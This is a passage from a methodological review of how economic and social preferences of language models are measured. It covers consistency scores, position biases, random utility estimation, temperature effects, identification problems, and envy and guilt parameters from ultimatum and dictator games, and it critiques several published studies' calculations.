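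Random choice is a weak baseline, though. A player that ignores the exchange rates and always spends half its points on each side scores a perfect 1. In the example, it would end with $50 and $100 in round 1 and with $100 and $50 in round 2. Each outcome would have required 125 points in the other round, more than the 100 available, so the two choices don't contradict each other. They maximize the product of the two payoffs, which is the constant-elasticity formula with an altruism weight of 0.5 and an exponent r close to zero. Always equalizing the two payoffs also scores 1, as do keeping everything and putting every point where it is worth most.

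To address this concern, Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5 reacted to prices. When dollars for one side became more expensive, it bought fewer of them, with an average rank correlation of −0.951 in the social version, against −0.681 for people. But a player that always splits its points in half gets a correlation of exactly −1, because a fixed number of points buys fewer dollars when dollars cost more. The correlation therefore can't distinguish a player that weighs the prices from one that ignores them.

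The fitted parameters are a little more informative. In the notation of the previous section, Chen and colleagues estimated an altruism weight of about 0.49 and an exponent of 0.52 for GPT-3.5, against 0.27 and 0.33 for people. These numbers imply that GPT-3.5 gives away about $47 of $100 when the recipient gets one dollar for each dollar given, and about $80 when the recipient gets four. People would give about $18 and $30. So GPT-3.5 didn't always halve its points, but started from an even split and moved toward whichever side got more from each point.

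Chen and colleagues suspect that scores dropped after the prices were reworded because of habits of language. Phrases like "50-50 split" are common in text about dividing things, and a model may fall back on the midpoint when the format is unfamiliar. But always splitting the points equally would have scored 1, so the actual choices were less regular than that. Misreading the prices could also lower scores without any change in preferences. A player who wants to put most points where they are worth more, but swaps the two rates, makes exactly the contradictory choices in the example and gets the same CCEI of 0.80.

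The score can't detect some motives, such as envy. Afriat's theorem guarantees an increasing utility function for consistent choices, but this doesn't exclude players who resent the other side's money. Andrews notes that an increasing function exists whenever the choices fit any function under which some nearby outcome is always better. The envy and guilt formula qualifies, because an extra dollar for each player always raises its value. The envy weight α matters only when a player is behind, and a player with these preferences never ends a budget round behind, since it can always keep more points. Two players with the same β but α values of 0 and 4 would therefore make identical choices in all 25 rounds. GPT-4o's score of 0.994 here doesn't conflict with its accepting $1 out of $100 as an ultimatum responder.

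A budget round also doesn't include another player's move, so the score doesn't measure reciprocity. Andrews suggests that tests with more than two goods would be more demanding, and that they are cheap to run on models. Checking pairs of choices is enough for two goods, but with payoffs for several other people, contradictions could also involve longer chains of choices.

### Moral questions with 100 possible answers

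*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied the same method to moral statements instead of money. In October 2024, Seror gave 39 models five statements, including that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm and that it is acceptable to risk harm to a few people to save many. The models rated their agreement from 0 to 5, first freely and then in 160 rounds with a limited budget of agreement. For example, a model might start from complete disagreement with every statement and have 12 units of agreement to distribute, with agreement on one statement using up twice as many. Seror listed 100 sets of answers that used up the budget and asked the model to pick one.

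The scores were far lower than in the budget tasks. Seror compared each model with 1,000 simulated players who picked at random from the same lists, and seven models scored higher than at least 95 percent of them:

| Model | CCEI | Share of random players scoring as high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gemini-1.5-flash-exp-0827 | 0.417 | 0.6% |
| claude-3-sonnet-20240229 | 0.400 | 0.8% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 0.400 | 2.0% |
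| llama3-70b | 0.389 | 3.5% |
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | 0.385 | 4.1% |
| llama3.2-1b | 0.333 | 4.5% |
| open-mixtral-8x22b | 0.385 | 4.9% |

Seror warns against taking the raw scores at face value. The 100 random options may not include a consistent model's preferred answer, which lowers its score. Seven of the 39 models passed, compared with about two expected by luck. But at least 96 percent of the random players matched or beat each of five models at the bottom of the ranking, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. Ties count against a model and may explain some of this, but having more models than chance predicts at both ends suggests that the score also moves for reasons unrelated to stable preferences.

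For the seven models that passed, Seror fitted a function in which utility falls with the distance from an ideal answer to each statement. All the ideal answers were between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. He reads this as a neutral moral stance that the models largely share. Random choices would probably give the same result, since random picks from these lists average near the middle. The smallest model, llama3.2-1b, answered 0 to all five statements when it could answer freely, yet its fitted ideals are between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror mentions self-censorship as a possible reason for the zeros, but the fitted function may not describe the model.

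Seror also tested whether the seven models could share one utility function. He drew 20 rounds from each model, grouped the models whose pooled choices satisfied GARP, and repeated this 500 times. Each pair of models landed in the same group in 24 to 48 percent of the draws. For this he had to set e at 0.333, the lowest score among the seven, so that a preference counted only if the rejected answers would have used less than about a third of the budget. Seror describes the result as a shared moral core, but the evidence for a common utility function is thin. He notes that two models can belong to the same group and still answer quite differently.

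### Options that shouldn't matter

A utility function assigns a value to an option based on what the option contains. If that value changes when the option moves from first place to second, no single function fits the choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this on twelve models. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and the model had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. Within one prompt, the model's scores for A and B always rank them, so contradictions can only appear between prompts.

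All twelve models fully passed two of the six checks. They preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and their preferences changed gradually when the portfolios' numbers did. The table shows scores out of 1 on the other four checks.

| Model | Answers with a listed letter | Ranks without cycles | Treats identical options alike | Ignores a worse third option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
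| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
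| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

In the third check, both letters stood for the same portfolio, so each should get half the probability. A score of 0.009 corresponds to a split of about 99.5 to 0.5. Buchanan and Foster consider this bias harmless because the model ends up with the same portfolio either way. They find it only where the options are identical or nearly so. In the last check, they added a third portfolio worse than the other two. The odds between the first two should stay the same, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. A score of 0.3 means the odds changed by a factor of almost six.

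High scores on these last two checks need the same caution as a high CCEI, because a model that chose by flipping a coin would score 1 on both. Llama 3.1 (8B) scored best on both, but its answers also responded least to the portfolios' contents. Buchanan and Foster estimate that Gemma 4 responded almost forty times as strongly as Llama did.

All twelve are non-reasoning models that answer in a single token. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that models that used more reasoning tokens violated the axioms of expected utility less often, so reasoning models might do better here too.

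The check on dominated portfolios doesn't apply well to choices about other people's money. Nearly everyone prefers more return with less risk, but $50 for the player and $90 for someone else is not clearly better than $50 each, because an envious player would turn it down. The effects of presentation are more likely to apply, because many social-preference experiments also list a few splits and ask for a one-letter answer. In Chen and colleagues' social version, GPT-3.5 similarly tended to choose the first or last option when the divisions were listed.

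Suppose a model's preference for an equal split over a larger total adds 1 to the equal split's score, and being listed first adds 2 to any option's score. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the equal split 95 percent of the time when it is listed first and 27 percent when it is listed second. A researcher who always listed it first would overestimate the model's concern for equality. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by showing every menu in both orders and averaging the two score gaps, which cancels the effect of position. Here the average is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which matches the assumed preference.

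Averaging over the order of the options doesn't remove the effect of adding a third one. Most researchers fit social preferences with a choice rule under which the odds between two splits depend only on those two splits. If adding a split that nobody would choose shifts a model's odds between the other two, as happened with portfolios, the estimated weight on the other player's money will depend on which splits the researcher included.

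## How parameters are estimated from model choices, and when they cannot be

A model whose choices contain no cycles acts as if it maximized some utility function, but the absence of cycles doesn't show which one. To estimate envy or guilt, a researcher has to choose a formula, decide how to treat answers that don't quite fit it, and find the best-fitting parameters. The simplest method has no rule for such answers and calculates each parameter from a single threshold.

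### Reading a parameter off a threshold

Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann (2011) used this method on individual people. For envy, they looked at the smallest share s that a person would accept as an ultimatum responder. At that offer the person is roughly indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so the acceptance condition from the Fehr-Schmidt formula turns around into

α = s / (1 − 2s)

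A responder whose minimum acceptable offer is $20 out of $100 has α = 0.33. The guilt parameter, β, was estimated from a list of choices between keeping the whole $100 and an equal split of varying size. Keeping everything is worth 100 − 100β, and an equal split that pays each player e dollars is worth e. Someone who switches to the equal split once it pays $40 each has β = 0.6. A plain dictator game shows only whether β is above or below 0.5, whereas each value of β has its own switching point on this list.

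Ross and colleagues applied the approach to language models. They sampled each model 100 times per setting at a decoding temperature of 1, so a model could accept an offer in some runs and reject it in others. Estimating a threshold from these mixed answers requires a rule. In another task, a choice between money now and $1,000 later, they placed the switching point where a model chose each option half the time. Some models don't have a single switching point. For a set of gambles, they required choices to switch in a consistent direction, and of their nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo met the requirement.

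The formula for α also magnifies small differences near an even split. A minimum acceptable offer of $40 gives α = 2, $45 gives 4.5 and $49 gives 24.5. LLaMA 2 13B rejected every offer, and its envy estimate was too large for Ross and colleagues to plot. If those offers included an even split, no value of α can explain the behavior, because the envy term is zero at an even split. In such cases the threshold method still returns a number or infinity, with no sign that the formula has failed.

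### Adding noise to the utility

The random utility model makes use of mixed answers. It assumes that the chooser adds a random amount to the value of each option and takes the option with the highest total:

U_i = V_i + λ · e_i

V_i is the value that the formula assigns to option i, e_i is a random draw and λ is the choice noise. If the draws are independent and come from a bell-like distribution with a longer right tail, called the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option i is

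P_i = exp(V_i / λ) / Σ_j exp(V_j / λ)

The proof starts by holding the draw e_i fixed. Option i is chosen over another option j if j's draw is below e_i + (V_i − V_j)/λ, which under the Gumbel distribution has probability exp(−t · exp((V_j − V_i)/λ)), where t = exp(−e_i). Multiplying these probabilities over all the other options and averaging over e_i gives the integral of exp(−Kt) for t from zero to infinity, where K is the sum of exp((V_j − V_i)/λ) over all options, including i. The integral equals 1/K, which is the formula above.

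Economists who apply this formula to people have to assume the Gumbel distribution. Buchanan and Foster point out that a language model answering with one token does not require this assumption. The sampling step already uses the formula, with the model's scores in place of V and the decoding temperature in place of λ. Researchers still have to assume that the scores follow the utility formula.

### A likelihood by hand

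Suppose a model is the dictator with $100 and can give $0, $25 or $50. In ten runs it gives $0 once, $25 twice and $50 seven times. While the model is ahead, its utility is 100(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g, where g is the gift. At β = 0.6, the three options have utilities of 40, 45 and 50. Dividing these by λ, set to 10 for now, and applying the formula gives probabilities of 19, 31 and 51 percent. The likelihood of β = 0.6 is the probability of the ten choices in the order they occurred, which is 0.19 × 0.31² × 0.51⁷, or about 0.00015. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

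| β | Gives $0 | Gives $25 | Gives $50 | Likelihood of the ten answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.00002 |
| 0.6 | 19% | 31% | 51% | 0.00015 |
| 0.7 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 0.00031 |
| 0.8 | 4% | 18% | 79% | 0.00022 |

The maximum likelihood estimate of β is the value with the highest number in the last column. A finer search gives β = 0.71, where the predicted average gift equals the observed average of $40.

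This estimate depends on having set λ to 10. Any two options differ in utility by (2β − 1) times the difference in gifts, and the choice rule divides that by λ, so β and λ affect the probabilities only through the ratio (2β − 1)/λ. With λ = 5, the best β is 0.61, and with λ = 20 it is 0.92. All three pairs give the same probabilities for every gift, so the ten answers show only that β is above 0.5, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not distinguish the pairs.

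Allowing gifts above half doesn't solve the problem, because those gifts add a third unknown, α, along with a second ratio, (1 + 2α)/λ. Changing the size of the pot doesn't help either, because the utility of one more dollar given stays the same. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) fitted α, β and λ to dictator offers of this kind. Unless the paper's procedure fixes the scale in some other way, different combinations of the three would fit the offers as well as the reported values.

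Changing the price of giving does solve the problem. If each dollar given up becomes $4 for the other player, a dollar given changes utility by 5β − 1, up to the point of equality at $20. The three pairs that fitted the ten answers equally well now predict different choices. With β = 0.61 and λ = 5, the model should give $20 about 58 times as often as $10. With β = 0.71 and λ = 10 it should do so 13 times as often, and with β = 0.92 and λ = 20 only 6 times as often. A few hundred answers at the new price would be enough to tell the pairs apart.

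### What decoding temperature does to the estimates

Suppose the model answers with a single token and its score for option i is

z_i = k · V_i + c

where k is the number of points that a dollar of utility adds to the score, and c is the same for all options. The model picks option i with probability proportional to exp(z_i / T). The constant c cancels, which leaves exp(k · V_i / T). This is the random utility formula with

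λ = T / k

Doubling T therefore doubles the estimated noise and leaves α and β unchanged. If the model in the example has β = 0.71 and λ = 10 at T = 1, its choices change with temperature as follows.

| T | λ | Gives $0 | Gives $25 | Gives $50 | Average gift | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1% | 11% | 88% | $46.70 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 10 | 8% | 24% | 68% | $40.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 20 | 18% | 30% | 52% | $33.40 | 0.71 |

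The average gift falls as T rises, as in the first section, but β is the same in every row, which is a practical reason to estimate it. Buchanan and Foster also recommend using the formula as a check, by refitting at several temperatures to see whether the preference estimates stay the same while the noise changes in proportion to T.

Varying the temperature T can't solve the scale problem from the previous example, though. It changes the ratio (2β − 1)/λ by a known factor, but k remains unknown, so it provides no new information about β.

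As T approaches zero, the choices no longer show how strongly the model prefers one option to another, and each question gives only an inequality. The example model gives $50 every time, which shows that no other gift has a higher utility, so β is at least 0.5. If the same model gives nothing when each dollar given up becomes only 33 cents, β is below 0.75. To narrow the range further, the researcher has to test more prices and look for a switching point, as before.

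For models with public weights, a researcher can read the scores directly instead of sampling choices, so the decoding temperature doesn't affect the estimates. Buchanan and Foster did this for seven models, regressing the gap between the scores for two investment portfolios on the differences in the portfolios' attributes. Return and risk explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the score gaps. The scores are the same on every run, so the remaining variation is misfit between the formula and the model.

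### When the model reasons before it answers

The result λ = T/k holds for a choice made in one token. Most recent models write out their reasoning first, so the temperature affects every token of the reasoning as well as the answer. The probability of a $50 gift is then the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that end in $50.

For example, suppose the first word of the model's reasoning determines how much it gives. One possible first word leads to an argument about fairness and a gift of $50. Four others lead to an argument about self-interest and a gift of $0, and each scores two points lower than the fairness word. At T = 1, the fairness word has a weight of e² = 7.4 against a total of 4 for the others, so the model gives $50 in 65 percent of runs. At T = 2, the fairness word has a weight of e = 2.7 against the same total of 4, so the model gives $50 in 40 percent of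 runs.

No change in λ can produce that, because with two options, more noise moves the choice probabilities toward 50 percent but never past it. A researcher fitting the guilt formula would find β above 0.5 at the lower temperature and below 0.5 at the higher one, and might conclude that the model's preferences had reversed. The same thing can happen even when the model does not reason before answering, if an answer has several token forms (with and without a leading space, for instance) or an amount takes more than one token to write. Settings that drop unlikely tokens before sampling also invalidate the result, so Buchanan and Foster turned them off. They claim an exact match only for one-token answers.

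Researchers can still fit a random utility model to answers that a language model gives after reasoning. The noise term is then an assumption about the whole process that produces the answer, as it is when the data are human choices, and it has no fixed relation to the sampling temperature T.

### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

A single noise parameter treats every departure from the formula as the same kind of error. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate several kinds at once, from repeated games with a scripted partner. Their utility function has weights for the player's own money, the partner's money, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. Besides choice noise, their model allows for

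- lapses, in which the player picks at random from the available actions;
- short-sighted choices, in which the player considers only the current round;
- discounting, which gives later rounds less weight;
- a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action.

If the lapse rate is ε, the share of short-sighted choices is ω and there are n available actions, the probability of an action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · P_full(a) + ω · P_one(a)] + ε / n

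The softmax formula gives P_full when applied to an action's value over all remaining rounds, and P_one when applied to its value in the current round only. A bonus added to the previous action's score represents the tendency to repeat it.

Lapses matter most when a language model is nearly deterministic. If the dictator in the earlier example gives $50 in 99 runs and $0 in one, choice noise alone fits the data badly, because noise large enough to produce a $0 gift should produce $25 gifts far more often. Adding a lapse rate of 1.5 percent, with hardly any other noise, makes the same 100 answers about 35 times as likely. Without the lapse term, the single $0 answer would inflate the estimate of λ, and also that of β in any game where the two are hard to separate.

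A selfish model that plans ahead can look generous. Consider a public goods game with two rounds, in which each dollar contributed returns 70 cents to each player and the partner's contribution in round 2 matches the model's contribution in round 1. A dollar contributed in round 1 costs the model 30 cents and brings back 70 cents in round 2, so a selfish model that plans ahead contributes everything in round 1 and nothing in round 2. A model that considers only the current round contributes in round 1 only if it values each dollar the partner receives at more than 43 cents. A researcher who assumed no planning would therefore infer altruism from the selfish model's first contribution. Choices in the last round avoid this problem because they cannot affect later payoffs.

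Abels and colleagues use Bayesian inference to estimate preferences and behavior together. They combine a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before any data, with the likelihood of the observed choices to get the posterior. Their priors on preferences are flat, but those on behavior favor players who plan ahead, make few lapses and follow their utility closely. They draw thousands of parameter sets from the posterior. If either selfishness or poor planning could explain a low contribution, some sets have low altruism and others have poor planning, so the range of altruism estimates reflects that uncertainty. In their tests, this joint fit predicted unseen choices better than a fit that assumed perfect planning.

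Abels and colleagues fix the scale by making the weights on money, inequality and the environment add up to one (counting the inequality weight as positive). The Fehr-Schmidt formula fixes it by giving the player's own money a weight of exactly 1. These conventions add no information, and a prior doesn't either. For the ten dictator answers, a researcher whose prior puts λ near 5 would report a β of about 0.6, and one whose prior puts it near 20 would report about 0.9. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't guarantee a unique separation between preferences and decision-making.

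### Choices that leave a parameter open

Economists call a parameter identified if, with enough data, only one value would fit. The scale problem in the dictator game is one failure of identification, and several others are common in experiments on language models.

Cook and colleagues could not estimate Gemma 3's parameters because it offered nothing in every dictator game they ran. Any β below 0.5 predicts this behavior with near certainty once λ is small enough, so the likelihood keeps rising as λ shrinks, and no single value of β fits best. Cook and colleagues infer that Gemma 3 has very little aversion to inequality. But a model with β = 0.45 would also offer nothing, and that value is close to the 0.42 that Charness and Rabin estimated from people's pooled choices.

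More samples of the same question don't help. Buchanan and Foster show that the information in a two-option question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of the options. A question that a model answers the same way 99 percent of the time gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as one where it chooses each option half the time. They suggest starting with a broad set of questions and then adding more near the point where the model seems indifferent.

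In a dictator game with a one-to-one price of giving, the total payoff is fixed, so we can't detect concern for the total from the player's choices. We also can't distinguish altruism from guilt. Separating these motives requires other prices of giving and options that leave the player with less than the recipient.

Even those aren't enough if the formula has separate terms for altruism, envy and guilt. Choices depend on only two weights on the other player's money, one for when the player is ahead and one for when it is behind, so they can't determine three parameters. Suppose a player values the other's dollars at 0.3, with β = 0.4 and α = 0. The Charness-Rabin formula has no separate altruism term and gives this player a weight of 0.54 when ahead and 0.23 when behind. Abels and colleagues use a single coefficient for inequality, whoever is ahead, and their formula gives the same player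 an altruism of 0.38 and an inequality weight of 0.15 relative to money. All three descriptions predict the same choices, so altruism estimates from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

**The player is never behind.** A dictator falls behind only by giving away more than half. If the data contain no such gifts, a large α fits at least as well as a small one. The Fehr-Schmidt formula can explain such gifts only as noise, so the estimate of α depends on how rare they are. Suppose a model gives $50 in 99 runs and $60 in one, and λ is 10. Odds of 99 to 1 imply 1 + 2α = ln 99, so α = 1.8. With five $60 gifts out of 100, α drops to 1.0. A few answers in which the model confused the amount it keeps with the amount it gives could cause that change. The choices of an ultimatum responder, or of a player choosing between listed payoffs that leave it behind, reveal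 α directly.

**A proposer's offer depends on how it expects the responder to react.** Suppose a selfish proposer in the ultimatum game can offer $50 or $40. If it expects the responder to accept $40 with 90 percent probability, the lower offer earns $54 on average, so it offers $40. If it expects 70 percent, the lower offer earns $42 on average, so it offers $50. A researcher who assumed that responders accept every offer would infer from the $50 offer that β is above 0.5, although the proposer has no guilt.

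Cook and colleagues chose the dictator game so that the risk of rejection would not affect the model's offers, but it may still do so. Their prompt describes the other player as accepting or rejecting the offer, even though a rejection leaves the model with the whole pot. Phi 4 justified one 40 percent offer by writing that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent, which is irrelevant in that game. Abels and colleagues reduce the influence of beliefs on their estimates by telling the model exactly what rule its partner follows, but the results may not apply to partners whose behavior the model has to guess.

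### Testing the estimator on players with known preferences

A researcher can find most of these problems before running any prompts by simulating players. The researcher chooses parameter values, uses them to generate choices in the planned games with the assumed noise, fits the model to those choices, and compares the estimates with the original values. If the estimates are off or depend on where the search started, the games can't measure the parameters.

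In the dictator game with gifts of $0, $25 and $50, fitting simulated choices does not reliably recover the parameters that produced them. With a thousand simulated answers from a player with β = 0.71 and λ = 10, one search would end near β = 0.61 and λ = 5 and another near β = 0.92 and λ = 20, with equally good fits. If half of the rounds have a price of one to four, all searches should end near the true values. Simulating players that the formula doesn't describe, such as an altruist or a player that lapses, can also show which parameter's estimate shifts to account for the difference.

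Passing the test shows that the design can work if the formula is right, but not that a real language model follows the formula. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a known preference, using two target levels of risk aversion. On new choices, their estimator returned 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. This is good evidence that the estimator works on a real model's scores. But the training pushed the scores toward the formula that the estimator assumes, so the test is easier than estimating the preferences of a model without this training.

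### Why the standard errors are too small

Fitting also produces a standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically change if the researcher collected the answers again. In the dictator example with λ fixed at 10, the standard error for β is 0.10 with ten answers and 0.01 with a thousand. Because the answers all come from one prompt, the standard error doesn't measure how β would change with different wording, payoffs or option order.

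Suppose that rewording the rules changes a model's true β by about 0.1 in a typical case. For W wordings with a total of N answers, the variance of the average β is approximately

0.1² / W + 0.1 / N

The first term comes from the wordings and the second, which is 0.01² when N = 1,000, comes from sampling. A researcher who sends one wording 1,000 times has a true standard error of 0.10, ten times what the software reports, and a million answers to that wording would still leave it at 0.10. Splitting the 1,000 queries evenly across ten wordings reduces it to 0.033.

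The software will also get this wrong for ten wordings if it treats all 1,000 answers as independent. One remedy is to recompute the estimate many times, each time randomly redrawing whole wordings with all their answers instead of single answers. Abels and colleagues do something similar when they compare predictions, redrawing whole scenarios to calculate uncertainty. They ran 500 scenarios per game, with different payoffs, numbers of rounds and partners, and repeated 100 of them ten times to measure noise. They described each game in only one way, so their intervals account for changes in the scenario but not in the wording.

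## Inequity aversion estimated from splitting money

Most published estimates of envy and guilt for language models come from the ultimatum game and the dictator game. Researchers usually compare them with estimates for people and conclude that models have more guilt and less envy. Sometimes they also conclude that models, unlike people, mind being ahead more than being behind. Both conclusions depend on which estimates for people the researchers use.

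### The human values

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 289 estimates from 40 articles that fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula to people's choices. They gave more weight to precise estimates and found an average envy parameter α of 0.467 (95 percent interval 0.30 to 0.64) and an average guilt parameter β of 0.331 (0.27 to 0.40). A person with these averages would reject ultimatum offers below 24 percent of the pot and give nothing as a dictator.

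The averages combine tasks that produce very different estimates. The unweighted mean of α was 0.63 in games where the other player could also act, such as the ultimatum game, and 0.12 in individual choices between payoffs. The mean of β was lower in games (0.11) than in individual choices (0.31). Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that in games α reflects reciprocity as well as dislike of inequality. So an α estimated from a language model's ultimatum game responses is best compared with 0.63, and a β estimated from its dictator game gifts with 0.31.

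Many studies of language models use older values for people. To match ultimatum results, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population with an average α of 0.85 and an average β of about 0.32. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann estimated each person's parameters separately and found averages of 1.18 and 0.47. A model with α = 0.7 would be less envious than people by either of these standards, but slightly more envious by Nunnari and Pozzi's average for games.

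### Guilt calculated from ultimatum offers

Ross and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The models played both roles of the ultimatum game with pots of $2 to $10 in whole dollars. The paper reports 56 game settings next to the fitted parameters but 10 in the appendix. Six models qualified for inclusion by correctly stating how much each player would receive in more than 80 percent of their answers. Ross and colleagues concluded that these six showed more guilt than people, and that all but LLaMA 2 13B, which rejected every offer, showed less envy.

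They calculated α from the smallest offer that a model accepted more than half of the time, which is the threshold method of the previous section. For guilt they used

β = 1 − (average offer as a share of the pot)

Blanco and colleagues use a formula of the same form, but they subtract the size of the equal split at which a person stops keeping the whole pot, so a smaller amount means more guilt. A guiltier proposer offers more, so applying the formula to offers would give the maximum guilt of 1 to a proposer who offered nothing and a guilt of 0 to one who gave everything away.

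The average offers that Ross and colleagues report show the effect:

| Model | Average offer | Guilt β from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 0.53 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 0.49 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 56% | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo offered the most and has the lowest guilt value. All six values are above the human average of 0.32 from Fehr and Schmidt, but people who offer 40 to 50 percent would also score 0.5 to 0.6 on this formula. The difference comes from the two methods of calculation, so it isn't evidence of higher guilt in the models.

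The envy result is better supported, because Ross and colleagues used the right formula for it and most of their models accepted low offers. However, the models they tested are now several generations old.

### An envy parameter of 0.454

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, ran the same game on Gemma-7B, a small model from Google. They used pots of $2 to $10, whole-dollar offers and 100 repetitions at a decoding temperature of 1. They estimated α at about 0.454 and β at about 0.542. The guilt value, β, is again one minus the average offer, which would put that offer at about 46 percent of the pot, so it has the same problem.

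The envy value of α = 0.454 doesn't fit the behavior that Corazzini and colleagues report. Gemma's acceptance threshold was close to $1, meaning that it accepted any positive offer. A responder with that α would reject any offer below 24 percent of the total, including $1 and $2 out of $10. If Gemma accepts $1 out of $10, its α can be at most 0.125.

The small pots are the likely cause. One dollar is 10 percent of a $10 pot, a third of a $3 pot and half of a $2 pot. A responder that always accepts the smallest positive offer, $1, therefore gets an α of 0.125 from the $10 pot, 1 from the $3 pot and infinity from the $2 pot. Corazzini and colleagues give thresholds of about $1.50 for versions of the prompt that assigned the players a gender. A threshold of $1.43 on a $6 pot, the middle of the range, gives an α of about 0.45.

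Corazzini and colleagues call Gemma's envy estimate of 0.454 substantially lower than the human range, which they put at 0.6 to 1.0. But it is close to Nunnari and Pozzi's weighted average for people, 0.467. Taken at face value, the estimate means Gemma is about as envious as the average person, although the behavior behind it suggests very little envy.

### Ten models as dictators

Cook and colleagues ran their dictator game on ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), collecting 120 offers from each. They varied the size of the pot, the point of view of the prompt and whether the model had to explain its offer.

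They also ran a "pie game" with eight of the models to check that the models responded to the rules. One player divides the pot into two shares and the other picks one. A selfish player should divide the pot equally, since the other player will take the larger share. All eight models came close to an equal division, including Gemma 3, which gave nothing as a dictator. Its zeros are therefore not just a habit of naming low numbers.

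The published parameters need converting to be comparable with other estimates. Cook and colleagues use α for the penalty on being ahead and β for the penalty on being behind, the reverse of Fehr and Schmidt's notation, and they report each parameter as a natural logarithm. For Mistral Small 3.1, the published α of 0.423 therefore corresponds to a guilt parameter of e^0.423 = 1.53. The table converts all nine fitted models to the usual notation, with λ as a share of the pot. The calculation for the last column is explained below.

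| Model | Guilt β | Envy α | Choice noise λ | Guilt β if envy is zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 1.49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
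| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Cook and colleagues compare these values with human averages they attribute to Nunnari and Pozzi. Converted from logarithms, the averages they use are 0.42 for guilt, which they call α, and 0.49 for envy, which they call β. Nunnari and Pozzi use the letters the usual way, with α for envy and β for guilt. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), an earlier version of their work, gives 0.426 for envy and 0.290 for guilt. Cook and colleagues therefore seem to have used the human envy average for guilt, and their 0.49 matches none of the averages in either version. Human guilt should be about 0.3, so the mix-up understates the gap between these models and people.

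Eight of the nine guilt values are above 1. Fehr and Schmidt set 1 as the limit because a player with a higher value would destroy money to reduce its own lead. For example, a player with β = 1.53 who had $60 when the other player had $40 would destroy $20 to make the payoffs equal. None of the 144 guilt estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected is above 1. The dictator offers are not evidence that the models would destroy money, because every dollar a dictator gives up goes to the other player.

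The values above 1 probably come from the scale problem described in the previous section, since dictator offers determine only the ratios (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ. Dividing one by the other removes the noise and leaves a single number that the offers can determine:

(2β − 1) / (1 + 2α)

For Mistral Small 3.1 this ratio is 0.40. Any α and β with that ratio fit the offers equally well, provided λ changes to match. Three such pairs are

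- α = 0 and β = 0.70, with λ = 0.06;
- α = 0.76 and β = 1, with λ = 0.14;
- α = 2.09 and β = 1.53, with λ = 0.29, which are the published values.

With α = 0 the model has more guilt than envy, and with the published values it has more envy than guilt.

The last column of the table gives β when α is zero. If envy isn't negative, this is the smallest guilt that fits the offers, except for Maverick, where it is the largest. Seven models have a minimum between 0.70 and 0.90, well above the human average even after this correction. Maverick is below 0.5 on any scale. OLMo 2 doesn't fit Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions at all. Its parameters imply more offers above half than below, and bringing β below 1 would require an α of less than −0.25, which means the model would gain utility from the other player being ahead.

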